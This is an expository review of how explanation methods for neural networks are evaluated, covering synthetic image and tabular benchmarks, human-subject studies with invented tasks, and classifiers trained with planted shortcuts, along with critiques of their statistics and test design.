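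The best method overall was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst.

### Removing parts from artificial birds

In CLEVR-XAI, researchers have to assume that the network uses the target object. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, instead measured what the network uses. They designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A computer renders every picture, so it can also render the same bird without its beak. The importance of part j is then:

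g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Here x is the image and f(x) is the network's score for the species. If the score is 8 for the whole bird and 5 without the beak, the beak's importance is 3. This value is measured on the trained network, so it holds even if the network did not learn the intended rule.

Removing a part such as a bird's beak from a photograph usually means blanking out some pixels. The result looks unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the blank patch instead of the missing beak. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by randomly removing parts from birds in half of the training images. During training, they counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as correct.

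In tests of 24 combinations of network and explanation method, the methods were fairly good at finding the important parts but worse at ranking them. Random ordering would average 0.5 for rank agreement, and the best score was 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58.

The results also depended heavily on the network. Averaged over the benchmark's three dimensions of quality, Grad-CAM scored 0.86 on the VGG16 network, about the same as integrated gradients. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.69 and integrated gradients scored 0.81. LIME averaged only about 0.3, mostly because the researchers treated its output as a yes-or-no map, which scores zero on two of the three dimensions.

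The birds were also used to check ProtoPNet, the classifier that explains its answers by matching regions to learned prototypes. Of 1,000 image patches that it matched, only 510 showed any of the same body parts as the prototype, and about a quarter showed no listed part of the bird. ProtoPNet does use these matches to reach its answer, but "this region looks like that prototype" means little to a person if the region is a wing and the prototype is a beak.

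### Extending the method to time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the same formula to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that differed only in colour. To get a time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance from every point to the centre, giving up to 1,251 numbers per bird. They removed a wing from the series by removing it from the picture and tracing the outline again, still measuring from the original centre.

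The tabular data has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of the features, after a sine function is applied to each, is above 0.6. Removing a number from a table makes no sense, so each value was lowered by one step and the change in the network's output was recorded.

They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. The similarity scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

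| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

No method did well on everything, and the researchers conclude that the best choice depends on the kind of data. But some of the differences probably come from the test itself. "Gradient" measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. For tables, the test defines the correct explanation as the change in output after a step of 0.01, which is almost the same quantity, so Gradient's near-perfect score is partly a result of that definition. Integrated gradients, with its baseline of zero, measures the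 effect of lowering a feature to zero, so it may be correctly measuring something different from what the test checks.

The silhouette scores have a similar problem. The correct explanation gives every pixel in a wing the same importance, so a heatmap that marks only the wing's edge loses points. LIME had the lowest similarity score for silhouettes, but it was the best method on another measure, which tests whether a heatmap separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. LIME worked with patches that already separated the bird from the background, which made it easy to find the bird but not to tell which part mattered.

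KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 probably reflects its setup. The researchers had it treat every point on the outline as a separate feature, and they suggest that this and a small set of comparison data could explain the result.

The time-series classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63. The test is still valid, because the formula measures what a model uses even when the model is inaccurate.

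### When parts work together

The removal formula can give strange scores when parts interact. For example, a model might output 1 if x1 and x2 are both present and 0 otherwise. At x = (1,1), removing either part changes the output from 1 to 0, so each part scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1. If the model instead outputs 1 when at least one part is present, removing either part from the same input leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0, although removing both parts would change the output to 0.

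Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, divide the credit differently. To compute them, one starts with no parts, adds them one at a time, and credits each part with the resulting change in the output. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. For AND, the part added last gets all the credit, and for OR, the part added first does. Each of the two parts is first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so each gets one half in both cases.

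| Model at x = (1,1) | Output | Removal score of each part | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1 OR x2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, so they are better than removal scores for dividing up credit. But they are the same for AND and OR, while removal scores show that AND requires both inputs and OR requires only one. A more complete test would remove the inputs one at a time and together.

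Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking test assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. The OR problem matters for their birds because a few parts can be enough to identify a species. For another score, they therefore list every sufficient set of parts and compare the explanation with the set it matches best.

### Building the model by hand

Researchers can also set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so that they know every calculation. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks this way, each with one kind of behaviour, and made matching data for each. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, some features cancel others, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug for fever. Programmers test software in a similar way, one function at a time. Researchers can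 also compile a written program into a small language model.

For most of these networks, the correct importance of a feature is the change in output when the feature is set to a baseline, usually zero. For AND and OR, Lee and colleagues divide the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip to reverse the output. At (1,1), the resulting importances match the Shapley values when both use the same scale.

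Even when the network is fully known, the researcher has to choose how to divide credit. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a switch is off and 3 when it is on. With x at 1 and the switch on, the output is 3. The XAI-Units benchmark removes x first, so x gets all 3 points and the switch gets none. Shapley values average over both orders, giving x 2 points and the switch 1. ShapleyValueSampling, which estimates Shapley values, had an average error of 0.073 on the hand-built version of this test, while integrated gradients had none. At least part of that error comes from how the benchmark defines correct credit, not from a mistake about the network.

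Hand-built networks are good at exposing bugs. One test includes features that can't affect the prediction, so their importance should be zero. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity with its activity on a baseline input, had an error of 62.9 because Captum, a popular software library, applied a normalization step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On trained networks, the same faulty code had an error of only 0.002, so testing only on those networks would probably have missed the bug.

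However, hand-built networks can exaggerate a method's weaknesses. On the test with cancelling features, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on hand-built networks and 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer of the signals needed by gradient methods drop to zero.

### High accuracy doesn't show which feature the model uses

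Many benchmarks rely on the argument that a highly accurate network must be using the features that define the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books. All the shapes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background couldn't reveal the class. Because the networks were about 99% accurate, the researchers concluded that the networks must be using the shapes, and that any background highlighted in a heatmap is an error.

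The accuracy shows that the networks get information from the shapes, but not that they use the whole shape, since one corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle. The networks might also use the background to separate the shape from the clutter around it, as with x1 − x2, and the accuracy doesn't rule this out. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather as possible suppressors in images.

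Lee and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with their own images of shapes on textured backgrounds. More than 90% of the importance fell on the shape in a standard image network, but only about 70% did in a vision transformer, a newer design that compares patches from all over the image. The transformer may have used the background more, or the explanation methods may work less well on transformers, and knowing the outline of the shape isn't enough to tell which.

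The best reply is to intervene on the trained network by changing the background while keeping the shape, or the other way round, and checking whether the output changes. Hesse and colleagues removed background objects one at a time, and for almost all of their networks the score fell by less than 5% at least 98% of the time. Such tests are much better evidence of what a network uses than accuracy alone. But they cover only the changes that researchers thought of, and removing one object at a time can miss objects that substitute for each other.

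### From artificial data to natural data

A method that does best on one artificial dataset may not do best on natural data, or even on other artificial data. For example, Grad-CAM was near the bottom on CLEVR-XAI, but on FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM with VGG16 tied for second among the 24 combinations of method and network.

In Katakam's tests, AGOP-IxG, the method that the paper introduces, had the highest rank correlation on all three artificial tables but came last of five methods on real census data. For the census test, Katakam replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. The differences between methods were tiny, and the test measures importance across the whole dataset, not in single predictions, so it doesn't refute the results on artificial data. But it also gives no reason to choose AGOP-IxG for real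 data.

Haufe and colleagues accept that artificial data can't cover every realistic situation, but they see finding counterexamples as its main strength. If a method highlights the wrong part of a cartoon bird under reasonable settings, there is little reason to trust it on an X-ray. Highlighting the right part is weaker evidence that the method would work on an X-ray. Hesse and colleagues also recommend testing on natural images. They tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, which barely changed their results, but the birds were still artificial.

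Semi-synthetic data, in which researchers add a known signal to real data, is a compromise. Haufe and colleagues cite a study that added artificial lesions to real brain scans. Such scans keep the complexity of real anatomy, but researchers still have to check that the network uses the lesions and not traces of the editing.

Researchers can also use artificial data to test the measures they apply to natural images. One measure, Average Drop, multiplies the image by its heatmap and checks whether the network's confidence falls. Domeniconi and colleagues tested it with a useless heatmap that had a value of 0.5 almost everywhere and so only dimmed the picture. This heatmap scored about as well as real ones. On both their shapes and FunnyBirds, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the true quality of the explanations. Measures based on ROAD, which replaces pixels in order of importance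 with values blended from their surroundings, did much better. Researchers who have only natural images can at least avoid measures that fail on data with known explanations.

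## Invented tasks for human participants

Even when researchers know the correct explanation, a test with people can fail if participants can solve the task without it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier image study in which people often succeeded even though the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places, apparently because they recognized the pictures.

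Researchers can get around this by inventing a task that nobody knows anything about, such as feeding aliens or classifying meaningless curves.

### How prior knowledge affects the results

Prior knowledge also affects how people judge an explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud while using an AI's predictions. They searched the explanations for signs that the model was wrong, but sometimes changed their own minds about which features mattered. One participant, guessing a person's occupation, switched from "psychologist" to "teacher" after seeing an example that mentioned the same organization.

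Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, tested what happens without such knowledge. They showed 242 people eight profiles each and asked whether the person in the profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed only age and education, and came with a prediction and a highlight on the feature that supposedly drove it. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves. For 106 participants, they also replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B".

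People who saw anonymous features agreed with the predictions more often than people who saw the real feature names. Among the latter, agreement was higher when the explanation matched their intuitions, for example that education matters more than age. In a familiar task, then, people can agree with a prediction just because its explanation fits what they already believe.

An invented task prevents this, but it also removes the intuitions people need to catch errors. Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the model can help a person with no relevant intuitions predict the model's output, but can't help them tell whether an output they have seen is correct. Their example is an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. Highlighting "basketball" can teach the alien that the model links this word to sports, but the alien can't judge whether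 the link makes sense.

Participants have no prior knowledge of an invented world, so such tasks are good for forward simulation and other tests of whether people understand the model. They are a poor way to test whether people notice the model's mistakes, unless the researchers first teach participants the right answers.

### Controlling the rule and the difficulty

An invented world needs a rule that people can learn from the explanations but can't easily guess. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) built a game in which participants feed a group of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they choose between zero and six leaves of each of five plants, which allows 16,807 different diets. A trained model then determines how much the group grows or shrinks. After every second round, all participants see a summary of their last two choices. Half also see a counterfactual explanation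 for each choice, showing a diet that would have worked better.

In the first experiment, the group grew faster with more of plant 2, but only if the diet included one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. This pattern didn't hold at six leaves of plant 2, so people couldn't succeed by always choosing the maximum. The researchers also shuffled the order of the plants for each participant.

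This rule was too hard to learn without help. All 19 people in the group without explanations ended with two aliens, the lowest number the game allows. People who saw counterfactuals did improve, but because the other group stayed at the minimum, the experiment could not show how much explanations would help with a rule that people can partly work out alone. Kuhl and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which only plants 2 and 4 mattered. Some people now improved without explanations, but those with explanations still did much better.

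A participant can end up with more aliens without understanding more, by copying the suggested diet. In the easier version, people with explanations correctly judged the relevance of 3.2 out of 5 plants on average, compared with 3.0 for people without them, so there was no real difference. However, everyone with explanations recognized that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57% of the others, so they had probably learned at least the main part of the rule.

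Kuhl and colleagues object to explanations that researchers write by hand, so they used a real model and computed its counterfactuals. A real algorithm sometimes produces unhelpful explanations, and a test should include those. However, this approach gives researchers less control. Their model was a decision tree that only approximated the rule, and they had to limit its depth because a more complicated tree might have recommended changes to irrelevant plants.

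The unfamiliar world can affect which explanation works best. In a follow-up, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), the same researchers compared two kinds of counterfactual. One was the smallest change that would have given a better result. The other had to be a diet from the model's training data, a common way to make counterfactuals plausible. The researchers expected the plausible ones to work better, but people who saw the smallest changes had more aliens in the last two rounds. One reason they suggest is that newcomers to an alien world have no sense of what is plausible there. Loan applicants know which changes to their income are realistic, so this result is weak evidence against plausible counterfactuals in lending.

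### Recipes and medicines for aliens

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used fictional aliens to study which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. The explanations were sets of rules such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". Under this rule, an alien that is calm, or grumpy in the rain, wants dairy or vegetables.

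They asked three types of question about these rules:

- **Simulation:** The alien is calm. What should it eat?
- **Verification:** The alien is calm. Will it be satisfied with this meal?
- **Counterfactual:** If the alien were laughing instead of calm, would its satisfaction with the meal change?

In one version of the experiment the aliens needed recipes, and in the other they needed medicines. The medicine version replaced moods and weather with symptoms, and foods with drugs, but kept the logic of the rules the same. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods were grains and which drugs were antibiotics, so participants didn't have to know this. The researchers invented drug names that started with the same letter as the type of drug, such as Aerove for an antibiotic, to make them about as easy to use as the names of foods. Every question was about a different alien, which discouraged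 participants from carrying over what they had learned.

The researchers also prevented some shortcuts. Each question listed three observations about the alien, and participants needed all three to find the answer. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the verification and counterfactual questions, so always saying yes would score 50%.

Lage and colleagues then varied the rule sets, using 2, 5 or 10 lines and putting 2 or 5 items in each rule's conclusion. They repeated the relevant terms 2 to 5 times and introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts. In an earlier version of the study, for example, one line defined "windy" as an alien checking the news or coughing, and other rules then referred to "windy".

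| Change to the rule set | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more item in each conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

After a correction for the number of tests, new concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions. Lines and items had significant effects only for medicines (the paper's text has this the wrong way round, judging by its table), and repetition had no significant effect in either version.

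Participants had to work through every new concept to get the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply, so the results don't show that a concept is inherently six times as hard as a line. The study also used only one rule set for each combination of settings, so an unusually awkward rule set could have affected the result for its whole condition.

The time added by each extra line also varies between studies. In the earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) used only verification questions and found that each extra line added between 3.3 and 3.8 seconds. A new concept added 8.4 seconds for recipes and 4.6 for medicines. New concepts added more time than lines in both studies, so the ranking seems more reliable than the number of seconds.

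Both studies also found that people were faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of defining it once and then using its name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. In their study, spelling the concept out saved about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for recipes. A designer who wants to shorten an explanation by introducing new terms should probably first test whether the terms slow people down.

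In the 2019 study, none of the changes in complexity significantly affected accuracy. The researchers think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people took longer on harder rules. They also calculated response times only from correct answers. People did make more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions.

### What the exclusions do to the result

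Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 367 of them. Participants had to answer all three practice questions correctly to be included, and those who failed the first set got a second set of three. The researchers also removed six people who took more than five minutes on a single question.

Excluding 59% of participants doesn't necessarily spoil the main comparison. Almost all the exclusions depended on practice questions that came before the main experiment, and each remaining participant saw both simple and complicated rule sets, so the filter couldn't put better reasoners in one condition and worse ones in another. The risk is higher when researchers exclude people for what they do after random assignment. In the follow-up to the Alien Zoo, Kuhl and colleagues used rules set in advance to exclude people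 who, for example, answered too fast or kept choosing the same failing diet. They kept 40 of 50 people in one group and 34 of 50 in the other. If one kind of explanation made more people give up, these rules would have hidden part of its effect.

The bigger problem for Lage and colleagues is who the results apply to, because the people who remained were already comfortable with logical rules. This raises overall accuracy and probably makes it harder to see accuracy fall as the rules get more complicated. It may also explain part of the difference between the studies in the effect of each added line, since Narayanan and colleagues kept a much larger share of people (452 of 600).

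*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version of the study, defends the filter by pointing out that real users would normally get training. The online experiment took about 19 minutes, which left little time for training, so the researchers selected people who already had the basic skills. This is reasonable if the future users are analysts who read rules all day. It is less convincing for doctors, whose expertise is in medicine and who may or may not have these skills. The paper leaves open whether such online studies can substitute for studies with experts.

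The aliens in the "clinical" version have familiar symptoms, but the drugs are fictional, the rules are arbitrary and a wrong prescription harms nobody. Lage and colleagues found 21 effects that were significant in at least one version, and 19 of them clearly had the same direction in both. For the other two, the result in one version was too uncertain to tell. Since both versions used the same logic with different words, the agreement is good evidence that the wording didn't matter much, but not that doctors choosing treatments and customers choosing recipes would respond to explanations in the same way.

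### Peaks and valleys hidden in random curves

Lage and colleagues gave people only correct explanations. Baer and colleagues studied how much it matters when an explanation is partly wrong, and their experiment is a good example of a complete design.

Each stimulus was a curve of 200 points. The researchers started with a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a random amount at each step. At a random position they added either a peak, which made the curve Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The peak or valley took up 30 points, and the random walk produced bumps of similar size, so people couldn't easily spot the one that determined the class.

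A heatmap over the curve showed which part the AI had supposedly used. There was no actual AI, so the researchers used the true class as its answer. The heatmap didn't show whether the highlighted part contained a peak or a valley, so participants still had to read the curve.

To make the explanations less correct, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. At 70%, the region had moved 9 points and still covered 21 of the 30 important points. They also added the same kind of noise to all four versions of the heatmap so that they looked equally realistic. Heatmaps from real explanation methods also differ in other ways, such as how spread out they are, which makes it hard to say whether correctness caused a difference.

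Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned each to one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Both sets contained equal numbers of peaks and valleys, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data.

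| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test curves right, while many others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations lowered the average mostly by reducing the number of people who worked out the task, rather than by making everyone slightly worse.

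Only 37 of the 200 participants could say afterwards that the AI used local peaks and valleys. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named this rule, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or may have found the rule hard to put into words. A study that relied only on written descriptions would have missed nearly half of these high scorers.

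Participants' ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group performed barely better than chance. These ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps.

### Choosing the number of participants

Before the experiment, Baer and colleagues had to decide how many people they needed. This depends on how much participants' scores vary, which they had to guess. They assumed that a person's accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere between 35% and 95%. The standard deviation of such a distribution is its width divided by the square root of 12:

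0.60 / √12 = 0.173

With 50 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

0.173 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.0346

This is about 3.5 percentage points, and it measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if they repeated the experiment. They used a one-sided test, which counts a drop as significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. The observed drop then has to be at least 1.645 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true drop has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger:

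(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0346 = 0.086

So a study with 50 people per group would detect a true drop of 8.6 points four times out of five. Detecting a drop half as large equally often would require four times as many people, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the group size.

The guessed standard deviation of 17.3 points was too low for the group with fully correct heatmaps. The actual figure was 23.7, because people in that group either worked out the task or didn't. Using the actual values for the 100% and 85% groups, the standard error is about 4.2 points and the detectable drop is about 10.3, but the observed drop was only 6.6. To detect a true drop of that size with the same reliability, the researchers would have needed about 125 people per group. A pilot study could have shown them in advance that scores would split this way.

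### Telling "no effect" from "inconclusive"

If a study doesn't find a significant drop, there may be no drop, or the study may be too small to detect one. To separate these cases, Baer and colleagues ran two tests on each comparison. The first checks whether the data rule out a drop of zero, and the second, a non-inferiority test, checks whether the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They chose 10 points because it equals two extra mistakes in 20 questions.

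| | A drop of 10 points or more is ruled out | A drop of 10 points or more is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant drop** | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| **No significant drop** | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

Two of their comparisons show why this is useful. Going from 100% to 85% overlap lowered accuracy by 6.6 points (standard error 4.2), which is 1.6 standard errors from zero, just short of significance, and only 0.8 from a 10-point drop. Going from 70% to 55% lowered accuracy by 1.9 points (standard error 2.6), which is less than one standard error from zero but more than three from a 10-point drop. Neither drop is significant in an ordinary test, but only the second result is evidence that the difference is small.

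| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 points | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 points | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 points | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

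The term "meaningful reduction" is slightly generous, because a drop qualifies if it is significant and could be 10 points or more, even without proof that it is that large. For the step from 85% to 70%, the best estimate of the drop is below 10 points.

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. But at 70% overlap, people were already within 4.4 points of guessing. A further drop of 10 points would have taken them well below chance, so the non-inferiority test was very likely to rule out a drop that large whatever the heatmaps looked like. Explanations with 70% overlap were nearly useless in this task, and the experiment can't show whether people would tolerate more errors in an easier task, where accuracy would start further above chance.

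Lage and colleagues found that more complicated rules had no significant effect on people's accuracy in the alien tasks, but they didn't test whether they could exclude an effect large enough to matter. The safest reading is that complicated rules slow people down and may or may not cause more mistakes.

### The limits of invented tasks

In all three invented worlds, the model is right by definition. Lage and colleagues treat the rules as the aliens' real preferences, the Alien Zoo uses its model to decide how many aliens there are, and Baer and colleagues set the AI's answer equal to the true class. This makes scoring simple, but participants can never use an explanation to find a mistake by the model, and finding mistakes is one of the main reasons for having explanations. Baer and colleagues suggest that future studies vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

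Participants also have little at stake. Baer and colleagues paid £3 for a task that typically took 12 minutes, and Lage and colleagues paid $3. A fixed payment rewards speed, because people who finish sooner earn more per hour. Lage and colleagues warn that this could explain why participants preferred the rule sets they could use fastest. Kuhl and colleagues offered a $1 bonus to the five best players in each Alien Zoo experiment, which at least rewards good decisions.

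These experiments also force people to pay attention to the explanation. The aliens' preferences are impossible to guess without the rules, and the Alien Zoo kept its feedback on the screen for at least 10 seconds before players could continue. This makes sense for testing whether people can use an explanation, but at work they can ignore it, and they may not read one that takes 30 seconds. The results are therefore closer to a best case, if they carry over to real tasks at all.

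Even with perfect heatmaps, more than half of the people in the study by Baer and colleagues scored below 80%, although they had a degree, had passed a comprehension check and got feedback on 20 examples. Some of the curves may have been ambiguous, because the random walk can partly cancel a peak. Some participants may not have understood what a heatmap is for, since 23 of the 200 described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the AI used. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much even perfect ones helped, or whether those with 55% overlap were misleading or just useless.

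## Planting a flaw in an image classifier and asking people to find it

Participants in the invented tasks had no chance to catch a mistake by the model. To test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, researchers train a classifier with a known flaw and ask people to find it.

The flaw is usually a shortcut, such as a hospital tag pasted onto every training X-ray of one class. After training, the researchers check that the classifier relies on the tag, then test whether people who are given explanations notice that it does. Some of the classifiers should be sound, because otherwise people who distrust every model would get a perfect score. Researchers can use the same procedure with clinicians as the participants, or with a language model that has a planted behaviour.

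### Checking that the flaw took hold

If the network ignores the tag, a heatmap that leaves it out is correct, but researchers who haven't checked whether the network uses the tag would count the heatmap as a failure. High accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the tag. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that a shortcut can stay hidden when the test images contain the same correlation as the training images.

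The most direct check is to add the shortcut to images that don't have it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure the effect with a spurious score. They take images without the shortcut that the model assigns to classes other than the shortcut's, add the shortcut, and calculate the share that switch to the shortcut's class. If the model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other classes and 180 of them switch to the tag's class when the tag is added, the score is 180/200 = 0.90.

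Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts they tested. This gives a clear contrast but leaves out models that rely moderately on a shortcut.

A high spurious score shows that adding the shortcut is enough to change the model's answer, but not how well the model does when the shortcut is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) checks both. The experimenters added a patch to between 0 and 95% of the training photographs of dogs. As that share rose, the network mistook more patched ships for dogs and recognized fewer dogs without the patch.

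### Two invented animals

People may also guess a planted flaw without help from the explanation. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes how this happens with photographs. In an earlier study, participants started reasoning about horse-riding equipment, which some knew more about than others. If researchers instead paste a dog into a bamboo forest, the picture looks odd and people suspect the background.

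Schuessler and colleagues therefore wrote software that draws two kinds of abstract animal, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is shifted inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". The software also controls the animal's colour and posture, the background colour, and the shape of the blocks, which ranges from cubes to spheres.

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used this software to plant two biases, one in colour and one in shape. Leg position runs from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the legs don't reveal the class. In that range Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so colour could help the network tell them apart. Outside that range, most Peekies had cubic blocks and most Stretchies had round ones,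 but within it the shape was random. Shape therefore predicts the class but adds no information beyond leg position.

To find out what the trained network relied on, Sixt and colleagues compared its outputs for pairs of images that differed in only one attribute:

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in the score | R² | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 | Relevant |
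| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 | Irrelevant |
| Posture: turning | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 | Irrelevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 | Irrelevant |

The relevant and irrelevant attributes differed little in their effect on the classifier's predictions. Changing the shape flipped 3.9% of predictions, compared with 2.6% for the background and 3.6% for bending. By the median change in the score, posture mattered more than shape.

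Only R² clearly separates them. It is the share of the variation in score changes that a straight-line fit to the attribute changes explains. Making the blocks rounder tends to push the score in one direction, while changing the background pushes it up in some images and down in others. R² is a sensible way to define a bias, because a biased network treats an attribute as evidence for one class. But participants had to judge how relevant each attribute was "for the system", and somebody who noticed that turning an animal can change the network's answer had a good reason to call posture relevant. An R² near zero also doesn't rule out a consistent nonlinear effect, or one that depends on another attribute.

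Sixt and colleagues registered the correct answers before collecting data, which stopped them from adjusting the answers to suit the results. The answers for shape and posture are still debatable.

### What 192 people found

The main study compared three ways of explaining the network. The simplest showed only the network's inputs and outputs, in a grid of 50 images sorted into five columns by score, from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other.

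Another group saw counterfactuals. The network was invertible, which means that it turns an image x into a list of features z and can also turn any list of features back into an image. Its score is a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = w·z + b

Adding α times w to the features changes the score by α(w·w). The researchers could therefore choose how far to move the score, change the features by the right amount, and run the network backwards to see the resulting image. They didn't need a separate image generator, which could have introduced its own errors.

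For the last group, an algorithm split the network's internal activity into ten recurring patterns, or concepts. The researchers showed this group the five concepts that correlated most with the score, though the correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.34). Each concept appeared as a set of example images with the matching regions highlighted.

In a preliminary study with 50 people, only 49% of those kept in the analysis identified the colour bias with the grid, which left room for improvement. For the main study, the researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees, had them watch three tutorial videos and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. They kept 192 in the analysis. Each participant judged five attributes as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would score 50%.

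| Correct answers | Grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| **Average** | **80.8%** | **84.5%** | **32.2%** |

The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall, but with so few participants, a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected. They helped people find the legs and the colour but made them worse at dismissing the background, though the researchers had not planned these comparisons by attribute. Without shape and posture, the two attributes with debatable answers, the averages would be about 87% for counterfactuals and 80% for the grid.

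The counterfactuals themselves caused the problem with the background, because they changed its colour slightly, by 0.045 on average on a scale of about 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twelve people noticed the change and concluded that the background mattered. The size of a visible change was also a poor guide to importance, because the counterfactuals changed the blocks' shape more than the animal's colour, although the colour influenced the network more.

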